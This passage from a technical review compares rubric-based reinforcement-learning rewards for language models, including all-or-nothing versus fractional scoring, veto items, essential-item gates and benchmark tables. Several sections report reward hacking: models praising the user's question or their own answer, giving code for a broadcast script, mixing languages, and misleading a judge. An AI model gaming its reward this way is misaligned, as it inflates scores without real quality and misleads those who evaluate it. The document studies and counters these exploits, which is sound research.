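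A simpler explanation is that the strict reward matches the test. AdvancedIF counts only complete successes, and a model usually does best on the measure it was trained for. He et al. mention this match as part of their explanation. If it is the whole explanation, the result is weak evidence that strictness produces better answers in general. The strictly trained model could score higher on AdvancedIF while satisfying fewer items on average, if its failures were concentrated in fewer answers.

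Researchers could separate the two explanations by training models with each reward over several seeds and scoring every model on both complete successes and the average share of items satisfied. If only the match between reward and measure matters, each reward should produce the better score on its own measure. If strictness helps the model learn more, the strict reward should produce better scores on both.

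*Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) comes close to this experiment. It trains three small models with each reward on about 16,000 prompts and tests them on four benchmarks, measuring complete successes on all four and the share of items satisfied on three. The all-or-nothing reward does better in 9 of 12 comparisons on complete successes and 6 of 9 on the share of items satisfied. This is weak evidence that it is better than the fraction reward, rather than just as good. On AdvancedIF, the share of items satisfied differs by at most 0.3 points between the two rewards. The largest gaps come from Llama 3.2 3B, whose training with the fraction reward became unstable.

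*Replay Failures as Successes* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite ranking with the same training set and the same three base models. The fraction reward wins 17 of 21 comparisons, all of them on complete successes, by an average of 0.7 points. Neither a simple match between reward and test nor a general advantage of strictness can explain this. The two projects used different training software and different versions of DeepSeek as judge, and such details may matter more than the choice of reward.

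Yamashita and colleagues ran three seeds of each reward with Qwen3-4B and found that the rewards gave nearly equal results on two instruction-following tests. MulDimIF covers many types of constraint, and IFM5 uses prompts with one to five constraints. The table gives the percentage of complete successes for some of these runs.

| Work | Base model | Test | All-or-nothing | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
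| He and colleagues | Llama 4 Maverick | AdvancedIF | 58.1 | 53.6 |
| *Rubrics to Tokens* | Qwen3-4B | AdvancedIF | 47.3 | 46.0 |
| *Rubrics to Tokens* | Qwen2.5-7B | AdvancedIF | 32.1 | 30.9 |
| *Rubrics to Tokens* | Llama 3.2 3B | AdvancedIF | 35.3 | 36.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | MulDimIF | 78.3 | 79.0 |
| Yamashita and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | MulDimIF | 88.3 ± 0.2 | 89.1 ± 1.0 |
| Yamashita and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | IFM5 | 56.4 ± 0.8 | 57.1 ± 1.7 |

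Maverick is much larger than the other models in this table and the only one with a gap of more than 1.3 points. All-or-nothing rewards may work better for stronger models, or the gap may be due to chance in one run. Nobody has repeated the comparison on a model of that size with several seeds, so Maverick's 4.5-point gap is weak evidence for all-or-nothing rewards in general.

### Partial credit when every item is required

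Each prompt in the training set of *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* has 10 to 40 items, with a median of 19. Every item is required, but the reward is the fraction satisfied. The paper's reason is that an answer satisfying 28 of 30 items should receive a higher reward than one satisfying 15, so that the model can learn from the difference.

Training Qwen3-4B on about 900 of these prompts raised the average share of items satisfied on held-out prompts from 57.9% to 73.4%. On AdvancedIF, which was not used in training, the share of responses meeting every item rose from 28.2% to 36.6%. A model can therefore get better at satisfying whole rubrics without a reward for doing so. This gain of 8.4 points is not really comparable with RIFL's 6.7, because Qwen3-4B started much lower and learned from rubrics written by experts. The result also comes from a single seed, and no model was trained with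 the all-or-nothing reward for comparison.

The same project tries to word its items so that partial credit does less damage. Its experts write each item as the smallest meaningful unit, not the smallest possible one, because an answer could otherwise collect points for fragments of a wrong result. Some of the strictness therefore comes from the items instead of the reward.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, also use partial credit, but on AdvancedIF's own prompts. They set aside 81 of the 402 single-message prompts for validation and trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the rest for 50 steps, with Gemini 3 Flash as judge. The average validation score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, and the number of perfect scores rose from 21 to 30.

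These gains are probably somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the best of ten checkpoints using the same 81 prompts they used to measure the gains. When they generated new answers and had GPT-5.4-mini judge them, the improvement shrank to 0.023, which could be due to chance. Answers became a third shorter, whereas the medical model's answers nearly quadrupled in length under a weighted sum. Perhaps padding raises the reward less when the instructions often limit length and format.

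### When a model can afford strictness

A model can learn from an all-or-nothing reward only if some rollouts for a prompt pass and others fail. How often that happens depends on the number of items and on how reliably the model meets each one. If items were independent and the model met each one 90% of the time, it would pass a 7-item rubric about half the time but a 19-item rubric about one time in seven.

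Maverick already passed 51% of AdvancedIF prompts before training, so if the training prompts were similarly hard, many of them would have produced both passes and failures for it to learn from. Qwen3-4B satisfied 58% of the items on ComplexConstraints, but with a median of 19 items per prompt, it would hardly ever have satisfied them all, so a strict reward would have given it almost nothing to learn from. Even the best model on that benchmark's public leaderboard in June 2026 passed only 40.4% of tasks. On the AdvancedIF subset, however, the similar model that Rao and Callison-Burch used passed 26% of validation prompts before training, so a strict reward would probably have given Qwen3-4B enough to learn from there.

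For very small models, even four items can be too many for a reward that requires all of them. *MDP-GRPO* (Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026) studies models of 2 and 3 billion parameters on prompts with one to six constraints. Before training, the models satisfy every constraint less than 10% of the time when a prompt has four. The paper rewards the fraction of constraints satisfied. This partial credit reduces how often all the rollouts in a group receive the same reward, and so provide no training signal, but it doesn't prevent it.

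The effect of starting ability is clearest on MathIF, a test that attaches instructions to mathematics problems. Yamashita and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B, which initially followed all the instructions on 25% of problems when it reasoned before answering. The all-or-nothing reward raised this to 41.9%, and the fraction reward raised it to 70.5%. The share of answers that followed every instruction and were also mathematically correct reached 22.6% with the all-or-nothing reward and 30.7% with the fraction reward.

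Without that reasoning step, the fraction reward again produced far more answers that followed every instruction (76.0% against 55.7%), but fewer correct solutions (27.1% against 31.4%). Slightly fewer answers achieved both (19.3% against 20.2%).

The mix of prompts also matters. On IFM5, untrained Qwen3-4B passes 56% of prompts with one constraint but 4% of those with five. Strict training still raised the five-constraint rate to 19.8%, close to the fraction reward's 20.5%. The easier prompts probably supplied the early successes, and the skills carried over to the harder ones. The single-group reward in the medical study also worked even though only a minority of rollout groups were informative.

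The half-and-half reward is a sensible compromise in principle. If no rollout in a group passes every item, the reward is half the fraction, and the model learns exactly as it would from the fraction reward because GRPO is unaffected by the change of scale. Once a rollout passes every item, the bonus for completeness takes effect. With eight items, a perfect answer receives 1 and an answer that meets seven receives about 0.44. Unfortunately, the evidence for this reward on AdvancedIF comes from the row with the inconsistent average.

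Zhang and colleagues make a strict reward workable in another way, by changing the prompt. Their method takes some failed answers and deletes the instructions each one missed from its prompt. Each answer then meets every instruction in its shortened prompt, and the model trains on it alongside the original failures. The reward stays all-or-nothing, yet the method beats both the ordinary strict reward and the reward for the fraction of instructions met in all 21 comparisons. On IFBench, a test with unfamiliar constraints, Qwen3-4B reaches 40.5% with this method, compared with 34.1% for the ordinary strict reward and 36.9% for the fractional reward.

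## Veto items added to stop reward hacking

He et al. added RIFL's two veto items only after the model had learned to mislead the judge. Other veto items also begin as a response to reward hacking, where a model raises its measured reward without improving what the reward is meant to measure.

Nobody can list every such trick before training. Mahmoud and colleagues found that a more accurate judge helps only partly, because it still applies the same incomplete rubric. Some researchers therefore add items once they see what the model is exploiting, and some make those items vetoes so that high scores on other items can't make up for failing them.

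### Praise for the question and for the answer

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with rubrics for creative writing, empathy and instruction following. In the early stages, which covered only a few abilities, the model quickly learned to exploit particular rubric items. They collected the rollouts with unusually high rewards, sorted the recurring tricks and wrote a separate rubric against them, which they applied in all later stages.

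The rubric forbids opening with praise for the user's question, such as "This is a great question," and praising the answer itself, for example in a closing note about how complete and well structured it is. An answer that does either receives zero, whatever its other merits. Presumably such sentences raised scores because a judge scoring warmth or completeness counted them as evidence of it.

The check searches the first sentence for praise of the question itself, so "Artificial intelligence is an interesting field" is allowed. For self-praise, it searches for a few fixed patterns, such as a note or a bold label followed by a compliment to the response. The researchers call this a deterministic filter, although the published version is a prompt for a language model. Such narrow patterns should make false vetoes rare, but the model can still praise itself in other ways.

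The veto is one of four changes that Huang and colleagues make to a weighted sum of scores. Another flattens the reward for a dimension once its score passes a threshold, which also limits how much a high score on one dimension can make up for low scores on others. A third models interactions between pairs of dimensions, and the fourth stretches the differences among high scores.

The trained model's average over seven writing, empathy and instruction-following benchmarks rose from 65.3 to 70.5, ahead of the much larger DeepSeek-V3 at 68.1. That gain came from the whole system, which includes more than 10,000 rubrics and training in stages, and Huang and colleagues report no run without the veto. As evidence for the veto, they state that training became more stable and could go on longer, without the sudden jumps in reward that had ruined earlier runs. But a veto removes the reward from the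 answers that caused those jumps, so a smoother reward curve doesn't show that the answers got better.

Rules of this kind can also suppress useful expressions of uncertainty. In *Kimi K2 Technical Report*, Bai, Bao and colleagues (2025) describe training Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 with rules against the same two behaviours. They warn that the model may overstate its certainty because the rules also exclude disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong". Huang and colleagues' filter checks only for praise, so it probably avoids this problem.

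### Writing vetoes while the model trains

A fixed rubric covers only the tricks that someone has already noticed. *CARE*, from researchers at Tsinghua University and Meituan, revises each prompt's rubric during training.

The method needs a reference answer for every prompt. GPT-4.1 wrote these answers using the rubric, and two other models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4, checked them for unmet items, invented facts and unsafe content. Both checkers accepted 93.8% of 10,000 candidates, and the 9,000 training prompts came from that pool. People checked 200 of the remaining reference answers and passed 199.

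Each training step treats a prompt as follows:

1. The model writes 16 answers, and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scores them against the prompt's current rubric.
2. The judge compares the highest-scoring answer with the reference answer. For each item the answer satisfied, it decides whether the answer meets the item in substance, as the reference does, or only exploits the wording. It skips failed items, since the model gained nothing from them.
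3. If the judge finds an exploit, it rewrites the exploited item or adds a new one. In either case the result carries the label "[Resist]" and becomes a veto item.
4. If it finds no exploit, it looks for the largest difference in quality between the two answers and turns it into an ordinary item, or sharpens an existing one.

The paper calls the repair in step 3 the Adaptive branch and the sharpening in step 4 the Chase branch. The extra comparison makes a training step 41% longer.

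An argument in the appendix explains why the judge examines only the best-scoring answer. In an idealized form of reinforcement learning, each step multiplies the probability of an answer by the exponential of its reward. With a constant step size $\eta$, the relative probability of two answers $a$ and $b$ after $T$ steps is

$$\log\frac{\pi_T(a)}{\pi_T(b)} = \log\frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)} + \eta\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\bigl(r_t(a) - r_t(b)\bigr)$$

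where $\pi_t$ is the model's probability for an answer at step $t$ and $r_t$ is the reward at that step. If the rubric slightly overrates $b$ every time, the error accumulates until $b$ becomes more likely than a better answer $a$. Errors about low-scoring answers matter less, because those answers become rare anyway. This supports correcting the rubric where rewards are high, but doesn't guarantee that any particular correction is right.

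The reward is the binary product $S \cdot \prod_{k \in V} v_k$, where $V$ is the set of "[Resist]" items. The weights are equal, so $S$ is the share of items satisfied.

In one of the paper's cases, a user asks for a script for a sports broadcast, and the model returns Python code. The original item checks only whether the output is a script. Because the reference answer is written for a broadcaster, the judge detects that the model used the wrong sense of "script" and adds a veto item requiring a sports broadcast or announcement script, "not a programming script".

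Suppose the rubric now has ten items. The code satisfies all but the new one, and a genuine but rough broadcast script satisfies six, including the new one. Averaging gives the code 0.9 and the script 0.6, so adding the item has not solved the problem. Making the new item a veto gives the code 0 and leaves the script at 0.6.

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) describes a case similar to the sports script. The paper trained Qwen3-8B repeatedly on one request for a survey paper about retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before answering. The starting rubric had a single item, for mentioning the first paper on the subject. One resulting answer was a Python program that loads a file of survey responses and ends with a statement that the code creates a survey of the field.

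In another case from *CARE*, the prompt is in Arabic and the rubric covers only the content. The model answers in a mixture of Arabic, Chinese characters and special symbols. The reference answer is entirely in Arabic, and the judge adds a veto item that allows only the language of the prompt.

Each of these vetoes applies to a single prompt, unlike the general bans on praise. If the model learns to praise itself everywhere, the judge has to detect the habit separately for each prompt. A revised rubric also takes effect only when its prompt comes up again, about 94 steps later. Training makes about three passes through the data, so only about two rounds of corrections can influence the model.

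Other methods add items during training without making them vetoes. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues derive new items by comparing pairs of answers (*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, 2025) and report gains of up to 8 percentage points over human-written rubrics alone. Shao and colleagues have a language model read all the rollouts for a prompt and write items against bad habits, such as copying retrieved text word for word to make citations look precise.

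To keep the rubric short, their method drops any added item on which all rollouts score the same. A prohibition can therefore be dropped once every rollout complies with it, and the prohibited behavior could then return until the language model writes the item again. CARE avoids this problem by keeping its vetoes, but it also keeps any mistaken ones.

### Does the veto add anything?

*CARE* tested the veto separately on Qwen2.5-7B-Base by training with the Adaptive branch alone, once with vetoes and once with the "[Resist]" items averaged into the reward. The table gives these results with some related runs. Arena-Hard 2.0 compares answers to difficult requests with those of a stronger model, InfoBench measures the share of requirements met, and FollowBench's CSL score counts how many of five increasingly strict levels the model passes in a row.

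| Training reward | Arena-Hard 2.0 | InfoBench | FollowBench CSL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rubric | 2.0 | 81.2 | 2.65 |
| Original rubric plus two general anti-hacking items | 2.4 | 82.0 | 2.94 |
| Adaptive branch, items averaged | 3.4 | 80.8 | 2.80 |
| Adaptive branch, veto | 5.3 | 82.9 | 2.91 |
| Adaptive branch, veto, no reference answer | 4.4 | 77.4 | 2.57 |
| Chase branch only | 9.3 | 81.1 | 2.98 |
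| Full CARE | 10.7 | 83.9 | 3.15 |

The veto beats averaging on all three scores and on the paper's five other scores for the same benchmarks. The researchers attribute this to compensation, as in the sports example. On InfoBench, the averaged items did slightly worse than the original rubric, so adding the prohibitions without a veto was not enough there.

The comparison doesn't fully isolate the veto's effect, because the judge writes items in response to what each model does, and the two runs probably ended up with different rubrics. The paper also reports no repeat runs for either version, so the differences of 2.1 points on InfoBench and 0.11 on FollowBench could be partly luck. Still, the results consistently favor the veto, which is moderate evidence that it helps.

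The two general anti-hacking items stayed fixed throughout training and had no veto, yet they came within a point of the Adaptive branch on InfoBench and slightly beat it on FollowBench. The veto's advantage over this much simpler method is clear only on Arena-Hard, where all these scores are low.

Gemini 3 Pro compared the models' answers to 300 held-out prompts with GPT-4.1's reference answers at intervals over 300 training steps. The model trained on the original rubric reached its best win rate around step 100 and then got worse. Adding the general anti-hacking items delayed the decline until about step 220. The Chase branch alone improved quickly but peaked around step 200.

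The Adaptive branch stayed fairly stable with or without a veto, so its stability seems to come from repairing the rubric. The version with the veto stayed at a higher level, but only full CARE kept improving to the end.

Full CARE is also the only method with repeated runs. Over three seeds, its average win rate was 24.0% at step 100, 35.3% at step 200 and 45.0% at step 300, and no two seeds differed by more than one point. The separate main run ended at 47%. Full CARE finished 23 points ahead of the Adaptive branch with vetoes (95% interval: 15 to 29 points). The interval reflects the choice of test prompts, not variation between training runs, but the gap is large. The Adaptive branch ended at roughly 22% to 24%, about where full CARE was after 100 steps, so vetoes alone explain little of CARE's late improvement.

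#### A similar test with images

A second comparison of vetoes with added scores comes from image generation. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, trained FLUX.2-dev partly on a reward model that predicts which images people prefer. They examined 205 failures of the trained model and found two recurring hacks. The model added unrequested, garbled text, and it drifted towards photorealism when the prompt asked for another style.

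They then trained again with a detector for each hack. Let $z$ be the preference reward after normalization, so that 0 is the batch average, and let $d$ be 1 if a detector fires and 0 otherwise. The preference reward becomes

$$\bar{z} = z - d\,\max(z, 0)$$

A detected hack removes any above-average preference reward but leaves a below-average one unchanged. The scores for following the prompt still count, so this veto applies only to the part of the reward that the hack exploits. Avoiding a hack adds nothing to the reward, whereas in CARE a satisfied "[Resist]" item adds to the average.

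The model trained with this veto won 63.5% of comparisons with the original model, while one trained with the detectors' verdicts added to the reward as another score won 52.6%. With a different preference model, the figures were 57.1% and 41.9%. A second judge also favoured the veto by a wide margin. Ban and colleagues argue that rewarding a model for passing a detector gives it a new target to exploit.

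However, the model trained with no detectors won 64.2%, which matches the veto version within the likely error. With the veto, more of the model's wins came from clean text and from following the prompt. These are single-seed results, and images may behave differently from text, but they suggest that a veto can be much better than an added score and still bring no overall gain over using no detectors.

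### When the veto item itself is wrong

CARE's Arabic item could easily be too strict. A good Arabic answer might give a company's name in Latin letters, and a literal-minded judge could count that as a second language. If the answer satisfies the other nine items, averaging gives it 0.9, and it still beats a poor answer at 0.6. The same veto that blocked the Python code gives it 0, so it loses to the poor answer.

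If the judge wrongly fails one of $K$ rubric items on an otherwise perfect answer, the reward falls by $1/K$ under averaging, but the whole reward is lost if that item is a veto. The error also recurs whenever the prompt comes up. CARE instructs the judge to repair items that are too lenient and to add missing ones, but includes no step for loosening a veto that is too strict.

The instructions include safeguards against bad vetoes. Veto items should be specific yes-or-no questions without vague words such as "appropriate", and a longer, weaker or differently written answer should not automatically count as a hack. In practice, hacks are hard to distinguish from answers that are only weak or written differently. The paper's list of exploits includes a code skeleton with no implementation, plain text where the user wanted JSON, and a formal document in colloquial language. A model could produce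 any of these because it isn't very capable, and zeroing the reward for informal wording is a severe penalty.

The reference answer is the main safeguard. To test it, the researchers had Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 review the judge's decisions that an answer was hacking, and had human annotators review a sample of 200. They then repeated the review for a judge that had not seen the reference answer.

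| Review of the judge's decisions | With reference answer | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Both models agree that it was a hack | 95.2% | 65.3% |
| The models disagree | 0.5% | 17.1% |
| Both models reject the decision | 4.3% | 17.6% |
| Human agreement | 99.1% | 67.1% |

Without a reference, about a third of the decisions were doubtful or wrong. The two reviewing models could be too favourable because they had also approved the reference answers, but the human figures are very similar. The review measures how often a reported hack was real, not how many hacks the judge missed. It also does not cover wrong verdicts on well-written veto items, which can cancel a good answer's reward too.

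After training without reference answers, the Adaptive branch scored 77.4 on InfoBench and 2.57 on FollowBench, below the original rubric's 81.2 and 2.65. Unreliable vetoes were therefore worse than none for following instructions. The harm did not extend to Arena-Hard, where the same model scored 4.4 against the original rubric's 2.0. Perhaps a mistaken veto often forbids a legitimate way of meeting a requirement, which matters most on benchmarks that check requirements one by one.

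This result fits the argument that a veto magnifies errors, but it doesn't show that magnification caused the harm, because bad items might also do harm when averaged. The experiments don't include a run that drops both the reference answers and the veto, which would help test this. If magnification is the problem, averaging should do better than the veto without reference answers, even though the veto did better with them.

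Ban and colleagues tested more directly what happens when vetoes apply to the wrong prompts. They normally switch each detector on only for prompts where it makes sense, since photorealism, for example, is a fault in a storybook illustration but not in a requested photograph. When they let the detectors veto images for every prompt, the win rate with one preference model fell from 63.5% to 55.9%. With the other, it barely changed, from 57.1% to 57.0%, although it fell by about three points according to the second judge.

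## Essential items that switch off the rest of the reward

The vetoes in the previous section penalize faults that a model picks up during training. A gate can also withhold credit for extra detail unless the answer meets the task's main requirement, such as reading the right value off a chart.

*Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that carry out banking tasks, uses the plainest version. It marks some rubric items as mandatory and applies the binary product, so failing any mandatory item that applies to the task reduces the weighted sum to zero. A program also checks some items. If the check fails, the item fails regardless of the judge's verdict, but passing the check does not guarantee that the item passes.

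For some tasks, the software gets the same result by subtracting 1 for every failed mandatory item and then raising any negative total to zero. The two rules agree because the weighted sum never exceeds 1. Without the last step, the four chest-pain answers would score 0.4, −0.4, −0.7 and −0.9, so the three failing answers would rank below the passing one and keep their order. Raising the negative totals to zero makes those three answers tie.

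### The mask in RLR3

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues at Huawei, 2026) describes a less strict rule. Its method, RLR3, trains Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, an open-weight model that answers questions about images. Several leading models each propose a rubric for every question, and a separate step merges the proposals. Essential items cover the core information the question asks for, and additional items cover supporting facts and intermediate steps. Each item has a weight of 1, 2 or 3. The rubrics are short, averaging about 3.2 items in the sample used to train the judge.

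Each item gets a score between 0 and 1. If an item has a definite target, such as an option letter or a time, a language model extracts the value from the response and a program compares it with the target. Otherwise the judge gives 0, 0.5 or 1. Neither the extractor nor the judge receives the image, because a model with the image might work out the answer itself and give credit for something that isn't in the response.

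Let $\tilde{s}_k$ be the score of item $k$ after a rescaling step described below. The reward is

$$\tilde{r} = m_{\text{content}} \cdot m_{\text{format}} \cdot \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \tilde{s}_k$$

and the first mask is

$$m_{\text{content}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if at least one essential item has } \tilde{s}_k < 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{if at least two essential items have } 0.5 \le \tilde{s}_k < 1 \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

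The reward becomes zero if the answer fails one essential item or only partly meets two. Yu, Wang and colleagues added this mask so that high scores on other items couldn't make up for shortfalls on essential ones. The sum isn't divided by the total weight, but GRPO removes that difference in scale when it standardizes the rewards within a group.

The mask still allows some compensation, because an answer may partly miss one essential item. Suppose a rubric has one essential item of weight 3 and one additional item of weight 2. An answer that half-meets the essential item and fully meets the additional one scores 1.5 + 2 = 3.5, which is higher than the 3 scored by an answer that fully meets the essential item but misses the additional one. With about three items per rubric, many rubrics probably have only one essential item, so the rule about two partly met items never applies to them.

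The second mask, $m_{\text{format}}$, is 0 if the answer gets stuck repeating itself or mixes languages. A separate rule gives zero to any answer that exceeds the maximum length for its task. Both are ordinary vetoes that apply to every prompt. CARE's language veto covers the same kind of fault, but applies only to the prompt where the judge detected it.

### When passing depends on the other answers

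The rescaling step addresses a problem with graded scores. If a program measures how closely a transcribed text matches the original, an answer with one mistake and an answer with ten can both score above 0.9. Their difference then hardly affects the reward. RLR3 therefore stretches the scores for each item across the group of rollouts:

$$\tilde{s} = (1 - p)\,L + p\,H, \qquad p = \frac{s - a}{b - a}$$

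Here $s$ is a rollout's raw score on the item, $a$ and $b$ are the lowest and highest raw scores in the group, and $p$ is the rollout's position between them, from 0 to 1. The lower limit $L$ is 0 if $a$ is below a threshold $\tau$, and 0.5 otherwise. The upper limit $H$ is 1 if $b$ is above $\tau$, and 0.5 otherwise. If all raw scores in the group are equal, each becomes $H$ if it is above $\tau$, and $L$ otherwise.

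The paper doesn't give a value for $\tau$. The natural choice is 0.5, which is the pass mark in the mask and the only value that always leaves the judge's scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 unchanged. The table uses 0.5 for three groups of three answers, assuming that each answer fully meets any other essential items.

| Raw scores on an essential item | Rescaled scores | Raw scores of the answers that fail |
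|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.6, 1.0 | 0, 0.33, 1 | 0.4 and 0.6 |
| 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 | 0.5, 0.75, 1 | none |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 | 0, 0.33, 0.5 | 0.1 and 0.3 |

The same answer, with a raw score of 0.6, passes in the second group but fails in the first because another rollout there did worse. Every answer in the third group is below the threshold, but the best one still passes because its score rises to 0.5, which the mask counts as partly met.

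The third result seems to be a side effect. Yu, Wang and colleagues set the upper limit of 0.5 so that rescaling could not give full credit in a group where every response fails. The limit does this, but a value of 0.5 is also exactly enough to open the gate.

A nearly perfect answer can also receive zero reward. Suppose the scores on two essential items range from 0.90 to 1.0 across the group, and one answer scores 0.95 on both. Both scores are rescaled to 0.75, so the answer has two partly met essential items and receives zero. If every answer in the group had scored 0.95 on both items, all of them would have received full credit.

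These effects occur only when scores are graded. Checks of formulas, option letters and dates return only 0 or 1, so rescaling doesn't change them. It does change scores for tasks such as transcribing text, drawing a box around an object or pointing to it. The paper doesn't report how many essential items have graded scores, and for mathematical questions there are probably few. A simple fix would be to apply the mask to the raw scores and use the rescaled ones only in the weighted sum. However, this would remove a benefit of letting the best failing answer through, which gives the model something to learn from in a group that would otherwise contain only zeros.

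### Which prompts the gate sees, and the results

A gate doesn't change the reward on a prompt where every answer passes it. So before training, the researchers sampled eight answers to each prompt from the untrained model and kept the prompt only if at least one answer got no credit on an essential item. This removed three quarters of the prompts in ViRL, one of three public datasets, and lowered the untrained model's average rubric score there from 0.82 to 0.42.

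The filter removes easy prompts but keeps any prompt with at least one failed answer, including those on which all eight answers fail. If the essential item is scored only as right or wrong, every rollout on such a prompt gets a reward of zero, and the model learns nothing from the prompt until some answer succeeds.

For each dataset, the team trained one model with RLR3 and another with a reward for the final answer alone. The table gives average scores over 15 benchmarks in mathematics, counting, charts, documents and general visual questions. The untrained model scores 73.5.

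| Training data | Prompts before filter | Prompts after filter | Final answer only | RLR3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 38,870 | 9,551 | 76.4 | 77.7 |
| OpenMMR | 74,145 | 26,070 | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| DeepVision | 92,491 | 55,550 | 77.4 | 78.2 |

RLR3 wins 31 of the 45 individual comparisons, loses 12 and ties 2. The largest changes include both gains and losses. With DeepVision, for example, the score on MathVerse rises from 73.9 to 79.6, while the score on DynaMath, another mathematics test, falls from 80.0 to 76.4. The paper's figures show a larger advantage on OpenMMR than on the other two datasets, but its text describes that advantage as smaller and suggests that visual puzzles are hard to write rubrics for.

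For every run, the researchers saved the model every 100 steps and reported the version with the best average on these same 15 benchmarks, which probably inflates the scores in both columns. This may not favour RLR3, because the models trained on final answers got worse more noticeably late in training. The paper reports no repeated runs, so an advantage of 0.8 points could be partly luck, though the direction is the same on all three datasets.

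These results don't isolate the effect of the mask. Compared with a final-answer reward, RLR3 adds items for intermediate steps, partial credit, a judge for items no program can check, rescaling and two masks. The extra items alone could explain the gain. The paper tests several parts of the judge separately, including whether it should see the image, but never trains a model without the mask.

### The same rule as a filter for training pairs

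An earlier method from the same team comes closer to testing the essential-item rule. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses the rule to choose data for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

The model writes 32 answers to each prompt. The judge scores every answer three times, and each item's score is the median. The preferred answer in a pair must fully meet all the essential items, except that it may partly meet one. The rejected answer must fail at least one essential item or only partly meet at least two. Only the preferred answer would therefore pass RLR3's mask. The weighted scores of the two answers must also differ by at least 5 points, and the method keeps the pairs with the largest differences, up to four per prompt.

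The researchers then dropped the distinction between essential and additional items and chose pairs by weighted score alone. On their own benchmark of visual tasks, the average fell from 61.01 to 58.36. Scores fell on all four parts of the benchmark, by amounts ranging from 1.8 points on understanding to 3.3 on knowledge. None of the other four changes they tried, such as choosing pairs at random among those with a large enough difference, lowered the average as much.

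This is the best evidence for RLR3's rule because the starting model is the same and the weighted scores are still used. A large difference in weighted score evidently doesn't ensure that one answer is right and the other wrong. But the evidence is indirect. The rule for preferred answers also discards those with repetition or mixed languages, and if the researchers removed that part too, its removal may explain some of the loss. They also report only one result per version, on a benchmark that outsiders cannot run.

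The DPO method chooses pairs of answers and never compares two that both pass, so additional items matter only through the size of the difference between a passing and a failing answer. RLR3 masks the reward instead, so additional items still affect how two passing answers rank against each other. In both methods, the model learns nothing from differences between two failing answers.

### Pitfalls that cancel the answer and the rubric

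Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V-Rubrics*, gate what an answer must avoid, whereas RLR3 gates what it must contain. They also train a model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on images, and start from the observation that a single unsupported object or chart value can undermine an otherwise plausible answer.

Gemini 3 Pro writes roughly seven rubric items for each of 50,248 training examples, using the image, the question and a reference answer. It labels each item essential, important, optional or pitfall, the labels that Gunjal and colleagues use. The first three kinds have weights from 1 to 5. Pitfalls describe likely mistakes or hallucinations.

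Let $R_{\text{ans}}$ be 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and let $R_{\text{rub}}$ be the weighted sum over the items that are not pitfalls. The paper prints the reward without its gate and describes the gate in words. Written out in full, with $P$ as the set of pitfalls and $s_j = 1$ when the answer avoids pitfall $j$, the reward is

$$R = \Bigl(\tfrac{1}{2} R_{\text{ans}} + \tfrac{1}{2} R_{\text{rub}}\Bigr)\prod_{j \in P} s_j$$

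A single confirmed pitfall removes all rubric credit, including the credit for a correct final answer. Training also includes a small reward for using the right format, which the veto apparently doesn't affect. Pitfalls have weights of −1 or −2, but the veto is the same for either weight.

The choice of gated items is a little odd, because the instructions to Gemini define an essential item as one whose violation makes the response "functionally useless", yet essential items only earn points. For example, a rubric might have an essential item of weight 5, an important one of weight 4, an optional one of weight 3 and one pitfall. A response with the wrong final answer that misses the essential item but meets the other two still receives half of 7/12, or 0.29, while a correct response that meets all three items but falls into the pitfall receives 0.

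One argument for this arrangement is that the final-answer reward already covers much of what is essential. An answer that misreads the key value in a chart will usually reach the wrong conclusion and lose that half of the reward as well. A hallucinated detail may not change the conclusion, so without a veto it would go unpenalized. However, Gemini writes the pitfalls before training starts, so they depend on its predictions of likely mistakes. CARE instead writes its vetoes after observing the model's behavior.

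Tian and colleagues handle technical failures sensibly. If the judge's reply to a pitfall question doesn't arrive or can't be read after several attempts, they don't apply the veto. A missing verdict on the final answer, however, counts as zero. If a missing pitfall verdict also counted against the response, a network error would cancel the whole reward.

The experiments compare three rewards, all starting from the same fine-tuned model. The averages cover four scores on tests of general and academic knowledge.

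| Reward | How the reward becomes an advantage | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | one advantage for the whole answer | 66.25 |
| Final answer and rubric | one advantage for the whole answer | 67.74 |
| Final answer and rubric | a separate advantage for each item | 68.04 |

In the last version, GRPO compares the 12 rollouts on each item separately. It applies an item's advantage only to the part of the answer up to the sentence that supports the judge's verdict. This changes which part of an answer gets credit, but it doesn't test the veto. No version removes the pitfalls or turns them into ordinary penalties.

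Even the runs in the first two rows differ in more than their reward. The run with the final-answer reward used batches of 480 prompts and several updates per batch, while the main rubric run used batches of 192 and a single update. On seven scores for visual mathematics, charts and logic, the two runs differ by only half a point (61.94 against 62.45). The results suggest that rubrics help somewhat with academic questions, but do not show whether the veto contributes.

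### A cap on unsupported credit

The gates described so far depend on the judge being able to tell whether an answer meets an item. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) found that judges often give credit for something that isn't in the answer. In one example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure and whether this varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only says that guidelines differ by region, but the judge still marks the item as satisfied.

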